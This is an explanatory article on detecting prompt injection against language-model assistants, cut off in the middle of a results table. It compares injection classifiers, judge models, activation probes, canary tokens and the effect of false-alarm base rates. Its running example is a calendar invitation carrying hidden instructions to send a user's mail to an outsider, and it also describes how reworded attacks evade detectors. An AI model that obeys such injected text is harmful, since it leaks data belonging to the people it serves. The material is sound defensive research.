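# Injection classifiers and canary tokens as detection layers for language-model security

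## Prompt injection and where a detector can stand

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which an attacker writes text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Defenders can detect it with injection classifiers and canary tokens, among other methods. An injection classifier is a second model, usually a small one, that scores how likely a text is to contain injected instructions. A canary token is a unique string that a defender plants in sensitive data, so that its appearance anywhere else signals a leak. Both are detection layers, so other controls have to limit the damage when they miss an attack.

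A language model generates text by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens that came before. Those tokens must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at one time. In a finished product, several parties contribute to this text. The developer supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and normally sits at the front. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to act as a helpful and concise financial assistant. The user's message follows, then the model's answer, then the next message.

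NIST's glossary defines agents as programs that take self-directed actions toward a goal that someone else has set. Liu (2026) describes the usual loop in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. The user assigns a task, the agent calls a tool such as an email search or a calendar lookup, and the text that the tool returns, called the tool output, enters the context before the agent decides on its next step.

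Suppose an office worker has an assistant that can look up her calendar, search her mailbox and send email. She asks it what her day looks like and whether she needs to prepare anything. One of the day's entries is an invitation from a stranger outside the company. Its description contains a plausible agenda, followed by instructions for the assistant to send some of her mail to an outside address. She may never scroll far enough to see them.

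The case is realistic. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes such attacks on Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations and email. The office worker's assistant also has all three capabilities that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger can write, and a way to send information out.

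### Why a model can take data for instructions

NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Some older technologies have fixed the same weakness. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could pass for a command. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, stopped this by moving the commands to their own channel. Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance what counts as a command.

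David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never go away as completely as SQL injection can. He points out that a database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The model therefore has no internal boundary between instructions and data for a defence to enforce. On this view, detection and training the model to prefer some instructions over others both impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

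Developers try to mark the boundary with role tags, which label sections of a model's input as the system prompt, the user's message or tool output. The model is supposed to treat tool output as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal representation of a passage's role follows these tags. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening and changed the tags around it. The style of a passage affected the results more than its tags did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning were classified as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with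 no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags.

Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in models other than gpt-oss-20b, so the evidence isn't limited to one conversation with one model. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data. The success rate rose from 2% in the group where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% in the group where they measured the most.

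Models often ignore injected instructions. When the same researchers hid ordinary injections in a web page, most of the models they tested, all OpenAI systems from 2025, complied in 0 to 2% of cases, though gpt-oss-20b complied in 26%. A stronger attack that the researchers designed raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. They suggest that a model might ignore the passage in the calendar entry either because it recognises the entry as tool output, and so treats nothing in it as a command, or because it matches the passage to attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to new attacks, and they argue that current defences rely on the second. A separate classifier also learns from examples, so it may also miss new attacks.

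### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the text reaches the model through content it retrieves, such as an email, a web page or a tool output, so the attacker never needs to use the assistant.

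Earlier research on prompt injection had assumed a malicious user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on several systems, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. The paper distinguishes passive delivery, where the attacker leaves the text somewhere a search may find it, such as a public web page, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it to the victim, as with the calendar invitation.

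*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of agents that use the web, lists suppressed or falsified information and unintended actions as possible aims of an attack, as well as theft. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a screening model approves it for interview. Nothing secret leaves the recruiter's system in that case, so the attack could succeed without triggering a canary token.

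Jailbreaking is closely related to prompt injection, and authorities disagree about whether the two are distinct. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance to obtain an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", called the same grouping a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note on an earlier NIST report. He objects mostly on practical grounds, because developers who take prompt injection to mean coaxing a chatbot into an embarrassing answer tend to conclude that it isn't their problem.

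Willison's narrower usage seems more helpful for detection. A jailbreak seeks output that the developer has forbidden. The passage in the calendar entry asks for nothing forbidden, and the assistant should have carried out the same request if the office worker had typed it herself. The passage is an attack because of who wrote it and how it reached the assistant, so a filter for harmful requests could miss it. Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap in direct injection, since a user may override the system prompt to get a forbidden answer.

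### Five places to look

The office worker's request passes several points at which software could check for an attack.

The first text a detector can check is the user's own message. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) study a gateway in roughly this position. It receives one string, keeps no memory of earlier ones, and either forwards the string to the model or blocks it. A gateway on the user's message can catch direct injection, but her message on this Monday is an honest question about the day's meetings, so there is nothing to catch.

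The assistant then calls the calendar tool, which returns the day's entries, including the stranger's. This is the last point before the injected passage enters the context. Liu places the detector here, between the tools and the agent, where it screens every tool output. The attacker in Liu's set-up can write the event description but cannot alter the user's request, the agent or the detector. If the detector flags an output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. Dropping the calendar output also removes the real meetings, and Liu counts the task as blocked whether the system drops the output or stops to ask. A detector in this position is attractive because it requires no change to the agent or the model.

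One check per request is not enough. An agent feeds its results back into its own context as it works, so a mailbox search, for example, brings in new text by other people that needs its own screening. Any passage the detector misses can influence later steps.

If the detector misses the injection and the model complies, the next visible events are outgoing tool calls, first to search the mailbox and then to send an email, specifying its recipient and body. A detector at this stage can check whether anything is leaving that shouldn't, without having to judge whether some text contains instructions. If a message in the mailbox contains a canary token, a program that compares outgoing email with a list of such tokens can find it by plain string matching. The program can prevent the leak if it checks before the email is sent, but can only report it afterwards. David C recommends keeping records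 at this stage in any case, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use, and suggests looking at failed tool calls in particular, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

A detector can also check the assistant's reply to the user. A canary token in the reply would show that the model has repeated material it was supposed to keep private, such as a marked passage of the system prompt. In the running example, the reply may well be an ordinary list of meetings, because the email left by another route a few seconds earlier. But a reply can also leak data, as Willison notes, through a link that carries stolen information back to the attacker when the user clicks it.

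The last place for a detector is outside the assistant. Suppose the mailbox also contains a honeytoken (a decoy record or credential with no legitimate use), in this case a user name and password. If the attacker reads the stolen mail and tries to log in, the login service can raise an alarm, perhaps weeks later. This alarm can work even if every earlier check failed, but it comes after the mail has been stolen.

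A classifier suits user messages and tool outputs, because it can catch an injection there before the model acts on it. A canary suits outgoing calls, replies and the later use of a credential, because it gives no signal until data has begun to move, though a classifier can score outgoing tool calls too. These placements explain why the two fail differently. A classifier can misjudge the text it reads, while a canary misses the theft of any data that doesn't contain it.

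### Hits, misses and the threshold

A detector on the tool outputs produces a true positive when it flags the calendar output with the stranger's passage, and a false negative when it lets that output through. It produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a calendar full of genuine meetings, and a true negative when it lets that calendar through. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,100 tool outputs, of which 100 contain an injection.

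| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 30 (false positives) | 970 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Many papers call it recall or the detection rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither can replace the other. For example, a detector that flagged every text would have a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%.

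Most classifiers produce a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In the invented example, a stricter threshold might cut the false positives from 30 to 10 and the true positives from 80 to 55. The detector would then have a TPR of 55% at an FPR of 1%. Researchers often compare detectors by their TPR at 1% FPR.

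Liu shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. On the tool outputs of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, some detectors catch many injected outputs at their default thresholds but also flag about a fifth of the harmless ones. When the threshold is high enough to hold false alarms to 1%, they miss almost every injected output. Some errors can't be fixed by changing the threshold. PIGuard, a publicly released injection classifier, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's bare confirmation that a password had changed. Even the 1% results are slightly optimistic, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used for the measurement, while an operator has to choose one beforehand.

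An attack can also get past the detector and still fail to affect the model. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector labels it harmless, and deliberately leave open what the model does afterwards. Even if the detector missed the calendar passage, the assistant might still just list the meetings.

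## How injection classifiers work and what they label

Most of the fifteen detectors Liu tested are encoders, language models that convert a passage into numbers but don't generate text. Developers first train an encoder on large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on a smaller set of texts labelled as harmless or as attacks.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a good example because Meta has published a model card and a paper about it. The paper, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), presents it as one part of an open-source set of safeguards for agents, which Meta also runs in production.

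### One tool output through Prompt Guard 2

Suppose the office worker's calendar tool returns about 1,300 tokens of titles, times, attendees and descriptions for a busy day, with the stranger's passage somewhere in the middle. Software between the tool and the assistant sends this text to the classifier.

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, describes a modified tokeniser that resists attempts to disguise a phrase by changing how its words split into tokens. The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, so the software cuts the calendar into three windows and scores each separately.

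Inside the encoder, each token starts as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the model adjusts each vector according to the other tokens in the window, through a mechanism called attention. The vector for "send" therefore ends up different in "send my regards" and "send the file". After the last layer, a small component called the classification head reduces the result to two numbers, or logits: *b* for benign and *m* for malicious. The softmax function turns them into a probability:

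p(malicious) = e^m / (e^m + e^b)

With invented logits of *m* = 2.1 and *b* = −1.4, the probability is 0.97.

Suppose the three windows score 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01. Liu uses the highest window score for the whole text and a default threshold of 0.5, so the system would flag the calendar. Taking the highest score means that harmless text around a bad passage can't lower the document's score, but it also gives a long document more chances of a false alarm. If every harmless window had an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold, a harmless document of ten windows would have an almost 10% chance of being flagged.

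The classifier only returns a label, so the surrounding software has to act on it. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 flags a poisoned blog, and the software drops it before a travel-planning agent can read it. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the blog, another safeguard has to catch the change in the agent's behaviour.

The "86M" in the model's name stands for 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta also offers a version with 22 million. Liu lists the same two models at 279 and 71 million. The model card counts only the "backbone", so the difference is probably the table that stores a vector for every entry in the vocabulary. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token window and the smaller one takes 19.3. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a price of $0.04 per million input tokens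 for a hosted version, or nearly 49,000 full windows per dollar.

Meta trained the classifier on harmless web text, ordinary prompts and instructions, public collections of injections and jailbreaks, synthetic injections, and attacks that its own testers had used against earlier versions. Training a classifier normally means minimising cross-entropy, which for each example is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Meta added a penalty based on the text's energy. In the research that inspired the penalty, energy is −log(e^m + e^b), which becomes strongly negative when either logit is large. Penalising strongly negative energy on harmless examples discourages the model from fitting them too closely. Meta wanted to reduce false alarms on kinds of text missing from the training data.

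On Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of .987, meaning that a random attack had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless text. But it caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% FPR, because some harmless texts scored higher than most of the attacks. The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 had a slightly higher AUC, .998, but caught 97.5% of attacks at the same FPR. The LlamaFirewall paper gives the newer model's AUC as .98, which is probably a misprint, since it would be lower than the older model's. Meta credits the jump in detection to the new training objective. The test used direct jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence of how well either model detects injections in content such as calendar entries.

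Prompt Guard 2 receives only the text it classifies. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, specifies plain text as the input and "benign" or "malicious" as the output, with no field for the user's request, the system prompt or the sender of an invitation. The classifier also scores each window of text separately, so it can score a quotation without the sentence that explains it if the two are in different windows.

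Some newer encoders accept a little more context. Sheltron takes a label for the source of a text and scores long inputs in overlapping windows. Liu also tried giving it the user's request, in an input segment whose use is undocumented. This reduced its detection of AgentDojo injections from 20.1% to 9.0% at a 1% false-positive rate, perhaps because its developers never trained it on inputs in that format. Extra context seems to help only detectors trained to use it.

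### Rules and stored attacks

Simpler detectors compare a text with a list of patterns. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes packs of regular expressions, which are character patterns that can match variations such as "password" and "passwords". Each pattern has a severity, and the program combines the matches into a verdict. This method is fast, needs no language model, and can be precise on known attack vocabulary, but paraphrased or translated attacks don't match the patterns.

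Other tools store earlier attacks as vectors. An embedding model converts each incoming text into a vector, and the tool flags the text if its vector is close enough to a stored one. This adds a pass through the embedding model and a search, but it can catch an attack that is similar in meaning to a stored one and worded differently. It can't recognise an attack that is unlike any in the store.

Munirathinam's own tool, prompt-shield, includes a compromise: a method from the study of genetic sequences. The method lines up incoming text with a stored attack word by word and gives partial credit for synonyms. It caught more reworded attacks on one public test set but raised ten more false alarms on another set of 339 harmless prompts.

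Munirathinam also tested a version of prompt-shield with only the regular expressions on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks not used in its design. It caught about 92% of the attacks that explicitly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect injections, which lack such wording. These figures come from the tool's own developer, but the gap is what one would expect from a method that matches wording, and such a method could easily miss the stranger's passage in the calendar.

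### Language models as judges

A general language model can also act as the detector. The operator gives it the text, asks, for example, whether the text contains instructions for an AI system, and uses the answer as the verdict. This requires no training, and the operator can change what counts as an injection by rewriting the question. However, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that the same judge model's accuracy varied across four prompts.

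The operator can also include the user's request in the classifier's input. Liu gave two judge models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first token of the answer, so there was no need to wait for a written explanation, and a threshold could be set as with any other classifier. In the calendar example, the judge can compare "what does my day look like?" with an instruction to send mail to an outside address, whereas Prompt Guard 2 has only the instruction.

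Each check requires a full pass through a model with more than eighty times the backbone parameters of the larger Prompt Guard 2. At a 1% false positive rate, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated classifiers. Liu used a single prompt, so a better one might have caught more.

Judges are themselves models that follow instructions, so the text they inspect may inject them as well as the assistant. LlamaFirewall's second safeguard, an experimental judge called AlignmentCheck, reduces this risk by leaving tool outputs out of its input. After each step by the agent, AlignmentCheck receives the user's goal, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest action. It then decides whether that action serves the goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues also suggest running Prompt Guard over this input first.

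In one of their recorded runs, the user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send each of them feedback. The judge accepted the agent's visit to the first site, then flagged a visit to a site the user had never mentioned. The two checks took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, a noticeable delay if a check follows every action. A smaller model would save time, but the researchers found that small judges block too much legitimate work.

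AlignmentCheck detects an injection by its effect on the agent, so it can't flag one until the agent has started to follow it. If the user asked for a summary, it might also miss an injection that changes only the summary's content, because the agent is still doing the requested task. Its prompt instructs the judge to assume that an action is fine when in doubt, which should reduce false alarms but makes borderline cases easier to miss.

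### Probes on activations and attention

Another approach is to look inside a language model while it processes the text. Ye and colleagues used probes to study how a model represents roles, and the same technique can serve as a detector. Fomin runs a text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and takes the vector of activations, **h**, from the final layer at the last token of the message. By that point attention has allowed the token to draw on everything before it. A logistic regression then learns a vector of weights **w** and a constant *c* that separate attacks from harmless text:

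p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *c*))

If the model is already processing the text, a linear classifier on its activations adds one weighted sum over a few thousand numbers. An operator who wants the verdict before the text enters the agent's context has to run the text through the model separately, which takes about as much computation as a judge of the same size. The operator also needs access to the activations, which rules out models available only through another company's interface.

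A probe can learn to recognise where a text came from instead of whether it contains an attack. Fomin combined 18 datasets, of which six contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising, for example, the formatting of a particular email archive. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy, which shows that the features contained enough information to do this. A high score on texts from the same datasets therefore doesn't show that a probe has found anything specific to attacks.

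*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses no attacks for training. It is designed for assistants with a narrow purpose, such as one that may discuss only recipes. It uses about 30 pairs of questions, each with one the assistant should refuse (a reason to recycle) and one it should answer (how to make a cake). At each layer, the method averages the differences between the paired questions' activations to get a direction **v** that represents breaking the assistant's rules. A new query's score at that layer is **h**·**v**/‖**v**‖, the component of its activation vector **h** along **v**. The system combines the scores from the most informative layers and compares the result with a threshold. It takes 0.11 seconds per query.

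The idea is that a model may still represent a request as out of bounds even when an attack gets it to comply. Wang and colleagues found that attacks lowered the score compared with a plain forbidden question, but that in the later layers it stayed well above the score of permitted questions. However, their method needs a clear boundary between forbidden and permitted requests. The office worker's assistant may legitimately read mail, send mail and summarise almost anything, so it's hard to write the 30 pairs for her.

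Attention provides a different signal. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that determine how much one token draws on another. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Attention Tracker, which selects a few heads whose attention shifts from the intended instruction to an injected one. It averages their weights and compares the average with a threshold.

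Jia and colleagues use all the attention heads instead. For every pair of tokens, one from the tool output and one from the user's request, they collect the attention weight from each head in each layer. A tool output of 1,000 tokens and a request of 20 tokens give 20,000 pairs. One version of their classifier averages the weights across pairs and classifies the result. The other passes each pair's weights through a small neural network before averaging, which preserves more detail and generally performed better. Both versions measure the relation between the text and the request, so the same sentence can receive different labels under different requests. Like other probes, they need access to the model's internals.

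### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection relies on a model's tendency to follow injected instructions. The operator instructs a detection model to repeat a secret string, and appends the text under inspection. If the model returns the secret, the text probably contained nothing that diverted it. If the secret is missing, the system flags the text. An ordinary calendar should leave the secret intact, but a calendar with an injected instruction about the user's mail may cause the model to start on that task instead. A model that resisted injections well would be a poor detector, because it would repeat the secret whatever the text contained.

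*DataSentinel* (2025) improves the method by fine-tuning the detection model against a simulated attacker. The training alternates between searching for injected texts that the current model fails to expose and adjusting the model to expose them. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over *x* of L(θ, *x*)

where *x* is the attacker's text and L is the detector's loss, which is high when it makes mistakes. In tests with nine existing attacks, the fine-tuned detector missed at most 7% of injections and raised almost no false alarms. Plain known-answer detection missed up to 21% of some attacks and flagged up to 10% of harmless texts on some tasks.

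Each text requires one run of a language model, though the expected answer is short. The detection model doesn't receive the user's request and isn't the model the attacker wants to reach, so a text could divert one and not the other. *DataSentinel* limits its claim that the method withstands attackers who adapt to it to cases where the injected task differs from the task the application was supposed to perform, so the claim may not cover attacks that only change how the assistant does its original job.

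### Three meanings of "injection"

These detectors don't all look for the same thing, and the label "injection" covers at least three definitions.

The narrowest definition of an injection is text that resembles known attacks. Prompt Guard 2 comes close to this definition. Meta trained it to find explicit, known attack patterns, and its "malicious" label covers only text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or the attempt would work. Regular expressions and collections of past attacks apply the same idea more literally.

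A broader definition counts any instruction found in data as an injection. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label along these lines. According to its model card, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the label covered commands that seem out of place and instructions that address a language model. Meta recommended the label only for third-party content, reasoning that web pages and documents shouldn't normally contain anything that looks like a prompt, whereas users give instructions all the time.

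Meta dropped the broad label in Prompt Guard 2, describing it in the newer model card as too broad to be useful. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the label produced too many false alarms when the classifier had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. Even with plenty of data and an interest in making the label work, Meta decided that text alone wasn't enough to support it.

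Jia and colleagues count an instruction as an injection only if it conflicts with the user's task. They rank the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above tool outputs, then compare each text with the instruction that ranks above it. A text is misaligned if it contains an instruction that attempts to override the intended task, aligned if it contains an instruction consistent with that task, and a non-instruction input if it contains neither. Their example of an aligned instruction is a grammar tool telling a writing assistant to simplify complex sentences. A detector that flags all instructions would flag this advice, even though the user called on the tool to get it.

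To test this, they used GPT-4o to generate examples for 80 simulated agents in eight domains, from coding to shopping. They trained the classifier on eight agents in each domain and tested it on the other two. Its false positive and false negative rates were a few percent at most. It did worse on the direct prompts in an outside benchmark, missing between 4% and 16% of conflicting instructions, but remained nearly perfect on the tool outputs. Because GPT-4o wrote the examples for all three categories, some of the classifier's success on the original benchmark may come from patterns in how GPT-4o writes each category.

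Jia and colleagues' comparison with other detectors shows how much a detector's score depends on the definition of injection. They describe existing detectors, including Prompt Guard 2, as designed to flag any text that contains an instruction. But on their simulated tool outputs, Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the harmless texts, even those with aligned instructions, and missed between 70% and 100% of the texts with misaligned ones, depending on the domain. These results fit a detector for explicit overrides better than one for instructions in general, and many of these injections presumably contained little that looked like an override. Letting such a text through may be correct under Meta's definition, but it counts as a miss under Jia and colleagues' definition.

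The conflict definition, which labels an instruction as an injection if it conflicts with the user's request, seems closest to what a user would want from a detector. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires knowing what the task permits. "Summarise this page" rules out nearly every instruction on the page, but "Deal with my inbox" could permit almost anything a sender asks for, so few instructions would clearly conflict with it.

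### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers about quite ordinary texts.

| Text that reaches the assistant | Resembles known attacks | Any instruction in data | Conflicts with the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's email asks for a file | No | Yes | Depends on the request |
| A security tutorial quotes an attack | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A web page asks for an unrelated, harmless task | Only if it uses familiar wording | Yes | Yes |
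| A product review asks the assistant to favour the product | Usually not | Yes | Unclear |

The instruction in the colleague's email is meant for the office worker, not the assistant. If she asked for a summary of her mail, the assistant should report the request and not send the file. If she asked it to answer routine requests, sending the file may be the job. A detector that flagged every such email would make an email assistant useless, so Liu's prompt instructed the judges to ignore ordinary requests between people. However, an attacker can write an email that reads just like a colleague's. Authorship may be the only difference between the two emails, and no definition in the table takes it into account. The mail system may be able to verify the sender, but it would have to pass that information to the detector.

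The tutorial is hard to classify because it quotes an injection rather than using one. Its author wants to explain the attack, not redirect anyone's assistant. The page is also harmless under a strict reading of Meta's definition, because it doesn't try to override anything. But a classifier trained on examples of attacks may well flag the quotation, especially if the explanation falls in another window. This error is called over-defence. The flag can still be useful, because Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can affect how a model treats it more than its labels do, so an assistant might conceivably act on the quoted instruction. Known-answer detection would directly test whether a model follows the instruction, though only on the detection model.

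A web page that asks the assistant to do something unrelated and harmless, such as writing a poem, is an injection by both of the broader definitions, because the user doesn't get what she asked for. Most detectors miss such texts. Liu tested detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, with each detector's threshold set at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard caught 93%, but its developers had trained it on other BIPIA examples. The first Prompt Guard came next with 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. Prompt Guard's developers had trained it with the broad "injection" label, which probably helped.

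The review is the hardest of the four. Meta illustrated the first Prompt Guard's "injection" label with a polite request that the assistant recommend one product over all others. The request doesn't explicitly override anything, so it falls outside Prompt Guard 2's definition. Whether it conflicts with the user's task depends on how the task is described. The assistant still summarises the reviews, as she asked, but she presumably wanted an honest summary. A check on the agent's actions would also find nothing wrong, and the injected task is so close to the original that it may not meet *DataSentinel*'s condition.

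Liu's results show that detectors can learn to catch related attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Sheltron caught 87% of them, while one of the judges caught 1%. Liu had asked the judges about actions the user hadn't requested, so the question may not have covered altered answers. A review that only makes false claims about the product, without instructing the assistant, isn't an injection under any of the three definitions, even though it could distort the summary just as badly.

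## False alarms, base rates and blocked work

When a detector flags a security tutorial or a colleague's email, it blocks harmless text. An operator can't work out how many such false alarms to expect for each real attack from the true-positive and false-positive rates alone. That number also depends on the base rate, the share of screened texts that contain an injection.

### Precision

Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain an injection. In the invented table of 1,100 tool outputs, the detector flagged 110, and 80 of those contained injections, so its precision was 73%.

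For a general formula, let π be the base rate and N the number of screened texts. Then πN texts contain an injection, and the detector flags TPR × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N texts are harmless, and the detector flags FPR × (1 − π)N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a company's assistants read a million tool outputs, of which 1 in 10,000 contains an injection. A detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%, roughly the rates of the better of Liu's judge models, would flag 70 of the 100 injected outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 70 of its 10,069 alarms would be real, a precision of 0.7%.

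| TPR | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 70% | 0.007% | 70 | 70 | 50% |

Catching every injection would barely improve the precision, whereas cutting the FPR to a tenth raises it about ninefold. But a stricter threshold normally lowers the TPR along with the FPR, so an operator would probably need a better detector to get from the first row to the third.

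The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Operators would struggle to measure their own base rate because they would have to find the injections their detector missed. The rate will be higher for a company that someone is actively targeting, and it is usually far higher still in test sets, which makes precision look much better in a test than in use. The detector in the invented table had a precision of 73% with one injected output for every ten harmless ones. At 1 in 10,000, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of 0.27%. Shire and Kim did this calculation for a detector they had trained themselves. Its precision was 89% when one text in ten was an injection, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000.

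### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, raised this problem for software that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. His first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

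Axelsson then imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 therefore belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every such record would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 67% of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system, since even a large change in the detection rate makes little difference.

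With the records grouped into 100,000 events a day, an FPR of 1 in 1,000 gives about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He also expected that, at this rate, the person reading the alarms would stop caring about them. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

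Unlike his system, an injection classifier can block a text without asking anyone. A false alarm then interrupts a user's work, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an attack would do. In the example with a 1% FPR, the detector blocks about 143 harmless outputs for every injection it catches. This is worthwhile if one missed injection would do more damage than 143 interruptions. But many injections would have failed anyway. If the model would have obeyed only 2% of them, the detector blocks about 7,100 harmless outputs for each attack that would have worked. That may still be worthwhile for an assistant that can send out a company's mail, but probably isn't for one that only suggests recipes.

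The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, as Axelsson also showed, though mainly because attacks are rare. The detector in the example lets 989,931 outputs through, of which 30 contain injections, or about 1 in 33,000. Without a detector, the rate would be 1 in 10,000, so the detector cuts the risk per output to about a third, which is useful but much less impressive than 1 in 33,000 sounds.

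### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent may read many tool outputs during one task, and false alarms add up over them as they do over the windows of a long document. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among *n* harmless outputs is

1 − (1 − FPR)^n

If a classifier checks 20 outputs during a harmless task, with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. If the system responds to every flag by stopping, rather than in some other way, nearly one in five harmless tasks never finishes. An FPR of 0.1% would reduce this to 2%.

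The errors are unlikely to be independent. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a bank's confirmation of a password change, so it would presumably flag that message for every customer who changes a password. When false alarms cluster like this, fewer tasks stop. The share of tasks stopped could be as low as 1%, if all the false alarms fall on the same tasks, or as high as 20%, if no task has more than one, so 18% is near the top of the possible range. Clustering isn't obviously better for users, though. A random false alarm might go away on a second try with slightly different text, but a customer whose bank always sends the same confirmation can never finish the task.

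### Judging detectors at very low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) conclude in *PromptShield* that a detector needs an extremely low FPR before anyone can deploy it. An application developer could use one to screen the requests that the application sends to a model, while a model provider might screen everything its customers send, including ordinary chat. The researchers study only indirect injection, and they treat chat as free of it because users are unlikely to attack themselves, so any flag on a chat message counts as a false alarm. For a provider with a huge volume of chat, even a small FPR means blocking many customers who did nothing wrong.

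Jacob and colleagues tested the first Prompt Guard on their benchmark, which combines chats, application requests and known types of injection. At its default threshold, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. They doubted that any provider would want to block 3% of legitimate use. To lower the false-positive rate to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988, where the detector caught only 12.8% of attacks. Meta had reported 71% at the same false-positive rate on its own test data.

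They also trained their own detectors, called PromptShield, and compared them with existing ones at four false-positive rates. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught at each rate. Their paper uses PIGuard's earlier name, InjecGuard.

| Detector | AUC | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
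| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
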